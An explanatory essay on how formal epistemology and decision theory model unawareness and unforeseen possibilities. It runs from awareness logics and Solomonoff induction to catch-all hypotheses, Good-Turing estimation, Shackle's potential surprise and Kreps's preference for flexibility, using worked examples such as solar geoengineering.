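Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. They argue that the principle about parts fails for at least some of these senses. For example, people can attend to a long safety report without attending to each sentence in it. But it is hard to see how anyone could conceive of "moths and pests" without being able to conceive of pests. So a standard model may be adequate for someone who has overlooked a possibility, but it looks much less suitable for someone who lacks the concept.

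### Models with room for unawareness

One remedy is to keep track of sentences as well as states. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Fagin and Halpern had already proposed a logic in which people must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. In the version that became standard, each agent is aware of a particular set of sentences in each state. The agent *implicitly* knows whatever is true in every state they consider possible, and *explicitly* knows only those truths whose sentences they are aware of. "The moth eats the cactus" and the longer sentence about pests are different sentences, so the conservationist can be aware of one and not the other.

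This is flexible, but implicit knowledge is an odd notion. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton knowing the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Such a model also has to belong to an outside observer, because anyone who read a model of themselves would become aware of whatever it showed they were missing.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead uses several sets of states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. In the conservationist's case, the richer set has four states, one for each combination of "eats the cactus or not" and "becomes a pest or not". A poorer set has two states, "eats the cactus" and "does not". Each richer state is linked to the poorer state left when the part about pests is deleted. The true state is one of the four, but the states she considers possible are the two poorer ones, where "the moth becomes a pest" is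 neither true nor false.

The proof now fails at its last step. The statement "she does not know that she is unaware of pests" is now true in every state whose vocabulary includes pests, rather than in every state. To know that she is in one of those states, she would have to be aware of pests, and she isn't. So the proof shows only that she is unaware of pests only in states in which she is unaware of pests, which is trivially true.

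These linked sets can also describe people who are unaware of different things. In an example Schipper gives, a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce that value by $20 but has not thought of an innovation that might add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The owner therefore thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, while the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120. Each knows that the other is unaware of the possibility they have thought of, so neither takes the other's willingness to trade at $100 as a warning. Economic theorems show that rational people should not trade purely because they have different information, but Heifetz and colleagues show that such trade is possible with unawareness.

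Halpern and Rêgo (2009) explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* that the linked sets of worlds correspond to a special case of Fagin and Halpern's logic, in which agents know what they are aware of, and are aware of a sentence exactly when they are aware of all its basic components. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) gets a similar effect from a single set of worlds by grouping worlds that an agent cannot tell apart because it lacks awareness.

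### Knowing that something is missing

KU introspection forbids an agent to know *which* event she is unaware of. It is easy to read it as also forbidding her to know that there is one, but these are different claims:

- There is an x such that she knows she is unaware of x: ∃x K(U(x)).
- She knows that there is an x of which she is unaware: K(∃x U(x)).

Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a specific thing. But people often know that there is something they are unaware of. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, a family doctor knows that specialists are aware of things the doctor is not, and that some of these could improve a patient's treatment.

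Halpern and Rêgo had earlier designed a logic that could express the second claim, but in that logic an agent could not be unsure whether she was aware of everything. The 2009 paper fixes this by letting the language differ from one world to another. For example, a doctor might consider two worlds possible, one where she has the terms for every relevant statement and one where there are further statements that use terms she lacks. She is aware of the same things in both worlds, and she can't tell which one she is in.

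*Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) shows that linked sets of states can represent the same kind of knowledge while keeping the 1998 conditions. In Schipper's example, a German hears an Inuit speaker say that "muruaneq" (a kind of soft, deep snow) fell today. The German can't tell what would make this true or false, but he realises that the speaker has something in mind that he does not.

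*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It drops necessitation and assumes only that whatever the agent knows is true and that she knows what follows from it. ¬K(Ω) is then meant to be the event that she does not know everything. Since whatever she knows is true, K(¬K(Ω)) lies inside ¬K(Ω). Since she knows what follows from what she knows, it also lies inside K(Ω). No state is in both, so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty, and so she can never know ¬K(Ω). Rathke infers that the agent cannot know whether she knows everything, and that learning more will not help. She may discover that she used to be missing something, but not whether anything is still missing.

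That inference is too strong. In this model, an agent who does not know Ω knows nothing, because anything she knew would imply Ω. She therefore doesn't know about her own ignorance either. If K(Ω) = Ω, then K(K(Ω)) = Ω, so an agent who knows everything does know that she knows Ω. Halpern and Rêgo's doctor is in neither position, because she knows a good deal about medicine, including that specialists know more.

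### Weighing every computable hypothesis

In the model with linked sets of states, the analyst sees the richest set and the agent sees a poorer one. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent could start with the richest set and have nothing left to conceive.

The best-known attempt to describe such an agent began with the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1964. The task is to predict the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, which could encode any observations at all. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a simple version. Take every rule for assigning probabilities to sequences that a computer could calculate, call them μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight w, with weights that add up to no more than 1. The probability of a sequence x is then the weighted sum

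ξ(x) = Σ w(i) × μᵢ(x)

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a version in which the hypotheses are computer programs that print sequences. A program ℓ bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ), as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

Suppose there were only three programs, with made-up lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Alternate between 0 and 1 | 4 bits | 1/16 |
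| Print four 0s, then 1 for ever | 7 bits | 1/128 |

The sequence 0000 rules out the alternating program. The other two still fit, and their weights are in the ratio 16 to 1, so the predictor gives another 0 a probability of 16/17, or 94%. If the next bit is 1, only the third program still fits. The predictor gave that outcome a probability of only 1/17, but it doesn't need a new hypothesis, because the third program was on its list from the start.

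The loss from being surprised in this way is limited. A standard penalty for giving probability p to the bit that comes next is −log₂ p, which is 0 when p is 1 and 1 when p is 1/2. Sterkenburg proves that the predictor's total penalty exceeds that of any rule on its list by at most −log₂ w, where w is that rule's weight. For the third program the excess is at most 7, however long the sequence.

AIXI, the top scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure, uses the same idea to choose actions. At each step it calculates the average future reward of every plan it could follow across all the programs that fit its history, weighting the programs by length as before. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

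According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment. If so, some programs on AIXI's list describe a world where the moth eats native plants, and AIXI gives them some weight before it sees a moth. No computable possibility would therefore be an unknown unknown for AIXI.

AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it. A program can produce estimates of Solomonoff's probabilities that rise towards the right values, but it can never determine how close they are. This limits awareness as well as accuracy, because a real machine working through the list of programs can't base its decisions on those it has not yet reached.

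Neth also points out that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a perverse enough language, the program for "ten 0s and then 1 for ever" is shorter than the program for "0 for ever". Solomonoff's defenders reply that predictors based on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that the method is uncomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth shows that this second reply undermines the first, because the computable approximations do not always come to agree. People who approximate the ideal in different ways may therefore keep making different predictions however much they observe.

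### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can do what Solomonoff's predictor was meant to do. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction, which Putnam thought was aimed at a "universal learning machine", as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

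The argument takes any computable predictor and constructs an infinite sequence that defeats it. Each step runs the predictor to get its probability for each possible next bit, then adds a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 0.5 or less.

For example, a simple predictor might learn from frequencies. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. When this probability is 1/2, the construction may use either bit, and here it uses 1.

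| Bits so far | Predicted probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The sequence that defeats this predictor is the simple pattern 101010.... The predictor never learns the pattern because it counts 1s and ignores their order. Its penalty is at least 1 on every bit, so its total penalty grows without limit, while a program that alternates between 1 and 0 has no penalty.

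If we added alternation to the predictor's list of hypotheses, it would do well on this sequence. But the improved predictor is still a program, so the same construction produces another sequence that it fails to learn. The new sequence is always computable, because calculating it only requires running the predictor and picking a bit. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

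Solomonoff's predictor escapes this limit only because it is not computable. Sterkenburg notes the awkward consequence that the average of all computable prediction methods is not itself computable.

Given the limit on the penalty, if the sequence that defeats the predictor had been on its list with any positive weight, the predictor's extra penalty would have stopped growing at some point. The penalty never stops growing, so the sequence was not on the list. Every computable predictor that works by weighing hypotheses therefore leaves out at least one computable hypothesis, just as the conservationist's table left out a column.

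The construction needs something that consults the predictor at every step and does the opposite of what it predicts. A human opponent with a copy of the program might do that, but moths don't. The proof doesn't show that a predictor will fail on the sequences it is likely to encounter, and it leaves open whether a more intelligent predictor would omit fewer of the hypotheses that matter. However, the sequence in the table is about as simple as a sequence can be, and the predictor would fail just as badly if the same sequence came from a flashing light unconnected to it.

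### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI is also separate from its environment, exchanging actions and observations with it like someone playing a video game. Real agents are part of the world they are trying to model, which creates additional difficulties.

The simpler proof is a counting argument. Suppose a robot has 3 bits of memory, so its memory can be in 8 different states. Its world consists of that memory and one lamp, which can be on or off whatever state the memory is in. The world then has 16 possible states. The robot doesn't have enough memory states to match each of these with a different one, so it can't keep an exact record of its whole world. More memory won't help, because the memory is part of the world, and each extra bit doubles the number of world states as well as the number of memory states.

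This result does not rule out an agent having a correct general theory of a world that includes it. The robot does not need a separate record of each configuration if its world follows simple laws, and a program can even contain a complete copy of its own text.

But a correct theory isn't always enough for prediction. Suppose the robot has to announce the probability that the lamp will be on at noon, and an engineer has wired the lamp to come on exactly when the announced probability is 0.5 or less. The robot may understand the wiring perfectly. If it announces 0.9, the lamp stays off, and if it announces 0.2, the lamp comes on. No announcement gives the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. Someone outside the room who hears the announcement can predict the lamp with certainty. The wiring does the same job as Putnam's construction, and the robot fails because its forecast is one of the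 causes of what it is forecasting. (It has thought of both outcomes, so this is a limit on prediction and not a case of unawareness.)

For AIXI, the consequence is more like unawareness. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it. If one of its available actions would drop a weight on the machine that runs it, AIXI could consider a program in which that action leads to no reward ever again. But it could not conceive of its own destruction as we would describe it, with the process that chooses its actions coming to an end, because it treats its actions as arriving from outside the world.

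An agent inside its world must therefore leave things out, but it can choose well with a coarse model. The conservationist doesn't need to know the position of every moth, and leaving out the drought did her no harm. Leaving out one particular column did hurt her, but none of these arguments shows that an agent of her size could not have included it.

### Planning without a complete list

Putnam's argument means that an agent cannot complete its list, but the agent can often find out that the list is incomplete. In the table above, the predictor rated 1 as more likely three times, and the next bit was 0 each time. If this happened a hundred times in a row, anyone tracking the results would conclude that the predictor was missing something, even if they couldn't say what. They could then bet less on its forecasts or stop betting on them.

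The theorem about unawareness also allows this, because KU introspection only prevents an agent from knowing which specific event it is missing. Schipper reports an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people should infer from past experience, and from what others have overlooked, that they too may be unaware of some things. This inference doesn't require the certainty that K stands for. If four of someone's last ten plans went wrong for unforeseen reasons, they have reason to expect it to happen again, even though they can't prove it will.

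Such expectations can even be probabilities. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022), Schipper considers a funding agency that supports one research project after another. The agency can assign a probability to the next project producing something unlike anything before it, even though it can't assign one to a particular technology that nobody has thought of yet.

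## Giving an unnamed possibility a probability and a value

Someone who expects to be surprised can be more careful, but to include the surprise in an expected utility calculation, she needs a probability that something she hasn't thought of will happen and a value for it if it does. It isn't obvious that either number makes sense. The conservationist can ask how bad it would be if the moth ate native plants, but it's unclear how to value "something else".

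### Whether a plan can include a surprise

Steele and Stefánsson think that a plan can account for a surprise, because people can expect to become aware of something without knowing what it will be.

Two arguments suggest leaving unawareness out of decision theory. One is about measurement. Decision theorists understand credences and utilities through choices. For example, if a person will pay up to 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is about 0.3. But we don't seem able to learn her attitude to an outcome she is unaware of from her choices, because describing the outcome to her would make her aware of it.

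The other argument is that advice about unawareness would be useless. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can notice the inconsistency and correct it, but she can't find a missing possibility by checking her list of possibilities.

Steele and Stefánsson call this scepticism reasonable and don't claim to refute it directly, but they point to partial answers. The economist Evan Piermont addresses the measurement problem by looking at whether people will pay to wait. Suppose a traveller can commit today to any plan she can think of, including conditional plans such as "if it rains, do this, and if it's dry, do that". She would then have no reason to pay for a delay unless she expected to learn something that none of her plans covers. If she does pay, her choice reveals that she expects a surprise, without anyone having to describe it to her.

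Suspecting that she has overlooked a possibility is useful to a person because she can run experiments that might reveal it and decide in advance how she will react if they do.

A planner should be most suspicious that she has missed a possibility when she is doing something new or unusually complicated. In the late 1960s, when scientists were sending information between computers the size of small houses, hardly anyone foresaw that people would carry computers in their pockets. People also face unknown possibilities in everyday decisions, such as when they go to an arts festival partly to discover artists they have never heard of. They can still compare going with spending the night at home.

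### Two kinds of catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two things that a catch-all column in a decision table could stand for.

An *objective* catch-all column covers every possibility that the other columns leave out. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any agent can grasp this. To understand "everything else", she would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities so that she could subtract the ones on her list, but she can't describe part of that set, and it may not even be coherent. A theorist could add the column for her and give it a probability of zero to record that she is missing something. But that would describe the theorist's view of her situation, and Steele and Stefánsson want to describe her own.

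A *subjective* catch-all covers only a broad class of possibilities that she suspects she has left out and may later be able to describe. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to go to the beach. She can think only of sunny and cloudy weather, and gives each a credence of 0.4. She has forgotten about mist, but she suspects there is some other kind of weather and gives it the remaining 0.2.

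People often reason with possibilities this vague. A commuter may drive instead of cycling because of the chance of "some unusual road incident", without considering whether that means a collision or an attack by magpies. The commuter could fill in these details but doesn't need to, unlike the beachgoer, who wants to and can't.

Someone who has never suspected that her list is incomplete has no subjective catch-all. The conservationist seems to have been in this position when she released the moth, so an accurate table of her reasoning would have no extra column.

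Many philosophers have thought that objective catch-alls are defective. They usually object that we don't know the content of a catch-all, so we can't tell how it relates to the evidence and have no basis for giving it a probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the problem. De Canson (2024) defends objective catch-alls in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*.

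De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing its content. Suppose someone who has heard only of novels and poetry receives a wrapped book. If she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many theories scientists have abandoned may be confident that nobody has yet formulated the true theory.

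Ordinary possibilities can be as obscure as a catch-all. Suppose a physicist tells a layperson that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity. The layperson understands these no better than "something else". If we refused to give probabilities to anything we understood poorly or found hard to assess, we would have to give up many of the probabilities we already use.

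De Canson also argues that standard probability theory requires catch-alls whether or not anyone expects a surprise. A person with a credence in "novel or poetry" must also have one in "neither", and the two must add up to one. When she first hears of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else". On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, and apparent expansion just refines the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson accept this for surprises the person expected, because she already had a column for them, but reject it for surprises she did not expect.

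The parcel and physicist examples show convincingly that evidence can bear on a catch-all, but they support the objective kind less strongly. The person with the parcel assumes it contains a book, and the physicist has in mind only theories of physics. In each case "something else" is a limited class, much like the beachgoer's missing weather. The examples also don't show how to value a catch-all in general. "Neither a novel nor poetry" is easy to value because almost any book is a modest present, but "none of the effects I listed" could mean something trivial or ruinous.

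The dispute matters less for practical decisions than it might seem, because both sides let a person who expects a surprise give it a column in the decision table and a probability.

### Solar geoengineering

The main example in Steele and Stefánsson's discussion is solar geoengineering. One version would cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried the technique on the scale needed to counter climate change. Even an organisation devoted to how the world should govern the technology admits that its side effects are mostly unknown.

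Made-up numbers can illustrate their reasoning. A policymaker gives a probability of 0.95 to the outcomes she can list, and values deployment at +10 in each of them. She gives the remaining 0.05 to the catch-all, and values deployment at −300 if the catch-all occurs. Abstaining is worth 0 in every case.

| | Listed outcomes (0.95) | Something not listed (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
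| **Deploy** | +10 | −300 | −5.5 |
| **Abstain** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for deployment is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−300) = 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so she should abstain, even though deployment is better in every outcome she can describe. By abstaining, she still maximises expected utility over the whole table, since the calculation already includes her caution.

The two options tie if the catch-all is worth −9.5 / 0.05 = −190. If she thinks an unforeseen effect would be less bad than that, she should deploy. For any probability p of a surprise, with the same gain of 10 from the listed outcomes,

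break-even value = −10 × (1 − p) / p

| Probability of something not listed | Value at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −990 |
| 0.05 | −190 |
| 0.08 | −115 |
| 0.20 | −40 |

A single value for so many possible surprises has to be an average. Some of them might be good, and the average may not resemble any of them. Suppose 19 out of 20 possible surprises would be worth 0 and the other would be worth −3,800. The average is −190, although a typical surprise would do no harm.

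An outcome already on the list can also turn out in unforeseen ways. For example, the policymaker can picture severe smog with everything else normal, but she suspects that smog could also be accompanied by things she hasn't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson group these other cases into a "local" catch-all and show how to work out its value from her preferences. Suppose she values smog with everything else normal at +2 and smog in general at −4, and thinks that if there is smog, everything else will be normal with probability 0.9. If v is the value of the local catch-all, then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × v = −4, so v = −58.

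This method doesn't work if she suspects that every outcome on her list depends on some feature of the world she hasn't thought of. She then has no fully described case to compare with the others.

### When abstaining has surprises too

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that abstaining is worth 0 whatever happens. If the policymaker abstains, the planet goes on warming, which could also have unforeseen effects.

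Suppose abstaining also has a 0.05 chance of an unlisted outcome worth −300. It then scores 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−300) = −15, and deployment, at −5.5, becomes the better choice. The two now tie if the surprise from abstaining is worth −110. If its chance is only 0.02, it would have to be worth −275. (The chance of a surprise can depend on what she does, so each option needs its own probabilities here.)

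The choice therefore depends on how the two options' surprises compare. Someone choosing a pension can ignore meteorite strikes, because a big enough meteorite would ruin every pension equally. A policymaker who adds a catch-all only to the unfamiliar option assumes that the familiar one is safe. That assumption may be reasonable for a garden, but it is much less reasonable for a climate that is already changing.

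### Getting a probability from past surprises

So far the 0.05 has had no justification. Grant and Quiggin recommend using the record of past surprises to estimate such a probability. Steele and Stefánsson explain that Grant and Quiggin also consider how complex a decision is, since complex decisions leave more room for omissions.

So the probability depends heavily on which past decisions we count. Suppose a department has made 30 simple decisions, one of which had a serious unforeseen result, and 10 complex ones, four of which did. The overall rate is 5 in 40, or 12.5%, but the rate for complex decisions is 40%. Geoengineering is surely complex, so 40% seems the better starting point, though it is based on only ten cases.

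When we can sort the items in the record into kinds, we can use a more exact method. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose an ecologist has records of 100 unwelcome effects of introduced species, and eight kinds of effect appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next effect will be of a new kind is 8/100.

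To see why, we can take out each of the 100 records in turn, treat it as the latest arrival, and check whether the other 99 contain an effect of the same kind. For eight records they don't, so 8% of the records would have been new if they had arrived last.

The estimate does not depend on how many kinds have appeared several times, because another example of one of those would be no surprise. It also applies only to the next unwelcome effect, so the ecologist still has to judge how likely a release is to have one.

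### Schipper's theorem

Good–Turing is a method of estimation. Schipper starts instead from a person's beliefs and asks what form they must take if they meet certain conditions. The person observes one thing after another and can't name any kind in advance. She can still refer to kinds by when they first appear, as in "whatever turned up second". The conditions are these:

- Two sequences are equally likely if they have the same pattern of repeats, whatever the order. For example, she thinks it just as likely that the first two of three observations will match as that the last two will, with the remaining one different.
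- She doesn't rule out any pattern beforehand.
- The chance of seeing a known kind next depends only on how often it has appeared and on how many observations she has made.
- The chance of seeing a new kind next depends only on how many kinds have appeared and on how many observations she has made.

Schipper builds on results by the statisticians Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell to prove that someone who maximises expected utility and meets these conditions must use the formula

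P(new kind next) = (α × K + θ) / (T + θ)

where T is the number of observations and K is the number of kinds seen so far. The number θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much each new kind makes her expect more of them.

We can picture her drawing balls from an urn, where heavier balls are more likely to be drawn. The urn starts with one black ball of weight θ. When she draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour. Drawing a black ball means something new has happened, so she puts it back with a ball of a new colour, of weight 1 − α, and another black ball, of weight α. If α is above 0, each novelty adds to the total weight of the black balls.

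Now suppose that the ecologist's 100 records contain 20 kinds of effect. Three people who all obey the formula could respond like this:

| α | θ | Chance that the next effect is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/101, about 0.01 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 8/101, about 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 15/101, about 0.15 |

The top row uses a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, which sets the chance of novelty at 1/(T + 1) however many kinds have appeared. The middle row nearly matches the Good–Turing estimate only because 0.35 was chosen for that purpose.

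The choice of α can change the decision. If we used these probabilities for the catch-all in the geoengineering table and kept its value at −300, deployment would score about +7 with a probability of 0.01 and about −15 with 0.08. The theorem reduces a vague question to two numbers, but it doesn't determine either one.

We can, however, use it to find out what they are for a particular person, which helps with the sceptic's worry about measurement. After 100 observations, someone who follows De Morgan's rule and values each extra dollar equally will be indifferent between a dollar for certain and a ticket that pays $101 if the next observation is of a new kind. We can offer her this ticket without telling her about any kind she is unaware of.

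### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the ones then held. He sees no strong reason to think that today's scientists are different, so he concludes that there are probably serious alternatives to current theories that nobody has thought of.

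De Canson quotes Henri Poincaré's image of scientific history as "the wreckage of one theory piled on the rubble of another". Stanford's argument is more relevant to unawareness because it concerns how much theorists manage to explore of the space of possible theories, rather than the theories themselves.

This argument supports giving substantial credence to a catch-all for fundamental theories, but it is hard to turn into a probability for a decision table because it doesn't determine how much credence to give. Critics can reply that far more scientists are looking for alternatives now than in the nineteenth century.

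A theory nobody has conceived of does not necessarily lead to an outcome nobody has imagined. Engineers who had never heard of relativity built good bridges. A policymaker could therefore expect deep changes in atmospheric science and still give a low probability to a surprise that affects whether to deploy.

### Putting a value on the unknown

We have less to base a value on than a probability. The best-known theory is Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014; final version 2017). In it, a decision-maker has a belief about how likely she is to discover unknown consequences, and a utility for consequences that she can't imagine and that may not exist. We infer both from her choices. If her preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with these two numbers included.

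For example, suppose the policymaker gives the catch-all a probability of 0.05 and considers deployment exactly as good as a guaranteed outcome worth 3. Then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × v = 3, so she treats an unforeseen effect as worth −130.

From that we can infer the value she acts on, but not whether it is sensible. A colleague who acts on −1,300 may be just as consistent. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Karni and Vierø interpret the number as how much the person likes being surprised in general. The philosopher L. A. Paul holds the related view that someone evaluating an experience wholly unlike any she has had can rely only on the value of discovery itself.

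Steele and Stefánsson disagree with both. If the unforeseen effects of major technologies have mostly been harmful, a policymaker has reason to give the catch-all a negative value, whether or not she likes surprises. This seems right, because someone who loves discovering new directors at a film festival can still dread a discovery about the stratosphere.

A newer model by Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, lets the chance of a surprise depend on the action. The agent has some theories about what causes what, and she realises that an action might lead to something none of them can explain. She has a guess, v*, at how much such an upheaval would be worth to her, including its effect on her later choices. For each action a, she also has a probability ξ(a) that the action will cause one. She values the action at

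ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the expected value of a if no such surprise occurs)

One of Halpern and colleagues' examples is a familiar story about colonial India. A governor who wanted fewer cobras offered a bounty for dead ones. People began breeding cobras to collect the bounty, some escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. In their version, the governor expects a result worth −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces the bounty, but the result is worth −5.

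This governor was certain of his theory. Suppose he had instead allowed a 0.3 chance that the bounty would have an effect he couldn't foresee, and guessed that such an effect would be worth −5. (Both numbers are made up, and for simplicity we ignore later periods and assume that doing nothing has no unforeseen effects.) The bounty would then have scored 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−1) = −2.2. That is worse than the −2 for doing nothing, so he would have left the cobras alone without ever thinking of cobra farms. Any chance above 0.25 would have led to the same choice.

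The model uses the same v* for every action, so if two actions are equally likely to cause a surprise, the agent chooses between them as if neither could. This limitation matters for geoengineering because the model can't represent the belief that an unforeseen effect of spraying the stratosphere would probably be worse than an unforeseen effect of planting trees.

The model includes an unspecified rule for revising ξ as the agent makes more observations, but no rule for revising v*. After a series of disastrous surprises, she might therefore expect more surprises, but she would not expect them to be any worse.

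### Shackle's objection

The economist G. L. S. Shackle, who wrote about surprise from the 1940s onwards, thought probability was the wrong tool for dealing with unnamed possibilities. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that risk analysts should adopt Shackle's alternative. Shackle accepted that a list of possibilities needs a "residual hypothesis" for everything nobody has thought of. But he considered it an "insidious fallacy" to believe that adding this entry solves the problem, because nobody can know what probability to give it.

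Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two of the founders of risk analysis, also saw this difficulty. In 1981, they imagined a critic who would never trust any risk analysis because of the scenarios it had left out. They replied by suggesting a catch-all category for those scenarios, but acknowledged that its probability was still a problem.

If an analyst makes the residual too small, she may later have to lower the probabilities of possibilities she has already assessed, because all the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose she gives the residual 0.05, and a new possibility then emerges that deserves 0.20. At least 0.15 has to come from the possibilities she had already assessed. One of those may be a serious danger, and policymakers may pay less attention to it once its probability has fallen. Derbyshire warns that analysts are likely to make the residual too small, as people did in the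 experiments with fault trees.

Shackle proposed measuring *potential surprise* instead. A person rates how surprised she would be if an outcome occurred, from 0 if it seems perfectly possible to a maximum of, say, 10 if she thinks it impossible. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so ten rival outcomes can all get 0, and she can add an eleventh at 0 without changing the others. To choose, she concentrates on each option's most striking good outcome and most striking bad one, considering both their value and their potential surprise.

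This solves the problem of where to find the extra 0.15, but the ignorance that Shackle complained about remains, because she still has to judge how surprising and how bad an unlisted outcome would be. It also discards information that can matter. She might consider an unforeseen effect perfectly possible, and give it a surprise of 0, whether its chance was 5% or 20%. But if the catch-all in the geoengineering table were worth −100, deployment would score +4.5 with a chance of 5% and −12 with a chance of 20%.

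### When the past is a poor guide

Shackle had another objection that is harder to answer. It concerns decisions that people can make only once, because making them changes the circumstances for good. Putting particles into the stratosphere on a global scale is probably one. We don't have 100 similar cases to count, and small field trials may reveal little about what would happen to the whole planet.

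Good–Turing and Schipper's formula both need observations from a process that stays much the same. Schipper's condition about order suits a funding agency that selects projects by the same procedure every year. The agency's beliefs also still apply after every discovery, because they concern only whether something is new, not what it is. But real discoveries can change the rate of later ones. If the agency funds the invention of a better microscope, it might then see more new things in a year than in the previous twenty.

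A record without surprises may also reflect a lack of variety. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that prays before dawn every day, believing the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so their theory has never failed. Anyone who estimated their chance of a surprise from this record would get a very low number, but the tribe would be surprised the first time they missed the prayer and the sun still rose.

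The estimate also depends on how people sort the record. If the ecologist had combined the eight rare kinds of effect into four pairs, no kind would have appeared exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate would have dropped from 0.08 to 0, even though nothing about the species had changed. One precaution is to try several reasonable ways of sorting and see how much the estimate changes. If it changes a lot, reporting a range of probabilities is more honest than reporting a single number.

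Value is even harder to estimate than probability. The natural counterpart to Good–Turing would be to average the values of past surprises. In the earlier case, one surprise in 20 is worth −3,800 and the rest are worth 0, so the true average is −190. A record of eight surprises has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no disaster, and its average is then 0. A single disaster makes the average −475, so no record of eight surprises can give an average close to −190.

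An estimated probability can be off by at most 1, but an estimated value can be off by any amount. None of the theories described here has a rule for estimating values comparable to the Good–Turing rule for estimating probabilities.

Instead of estimating the value of a surprise, the policymaker can work out the break-even value and ask whether the true one is likely to be worse. With a probability of 0.08, she only has to judge whether an unforeseen effect of deployment would be worse, on average, than −115, or eleven and a half times as bad as the expected benefit is good. That would be easy to judge for a film festival, but well-informed people could reasonably disagree about the stratosphere, and then the table can't settle what she should do.

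## Choosing actions when surprises are expected

People who can't agree on how bad a surprise would be can still keep several responses available. Someone who packs both a coat and a swimsuit doesn't have to predict the weather or know why the forecast might be wrong. Economists have worked out how to value this kind of preparation and what it reveals about the person preparing.

### Keeping two dishes on the menu

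Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose in two stages. They choose a menu today, and later they choose one item from it. Suppose a guest has to tell a restaurant now which dishes to have ready for her in three months' time. She may turn out to want something filling or something light, and she values the dishes like this (the numbers are made up):

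| | If she wants something filling | If she wants something light |
|---|---|---|
| **Curry** | 10 | 3 |
| **Soup** | 4 | 8 |

Kreps values a menu by taking the best item on it under each possible future taste and adding up the results:

V(menu) = Σ (the highest U(item, s) on the menu), summed over every future taste s

Curry alone scores 10 + 3 = 13, and soup alone scores 4 + 8 = 12. A menu offering both dishes scores 10 + 8 = 18, because she will eat the curry in one case and the soup in the other. The formula has no separate probabilities, but a more likely taste can have larger numbers. If she were certain to want something filling, both dishes would be worth no more than the curry alone. So a guest who strictly prefers the longer menu to either dish alone must be unsure what she will want.

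The formula contains only rankings of dishes, so she doesn't need to know what might change her mind. She could develop an allergy to something in the curry, or a doctor could put her on a diet nobody has invented yet. The formula covers even a cause she has never thought of, provided that it makes her want the soup. In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. In a passage that Dekel et al. (1998) quote, Kreps wrote that we find out whether someone expects the unforeseen by asking "how much flexibility he wishes to preserve in the future".

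A wish for flexibility is better evidence that someone expects surprises if it remains after she has planned for every contingency she can list. The wish alone isn't enough, since the guest may just not know how hungry she will be. A conservationist might agree on what to do if the moth eats the cactus and what to do if it doesn't, yet still refuse to give up her right to change course. She apparently suspects that something else could happen.

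### Which futures someone allows for

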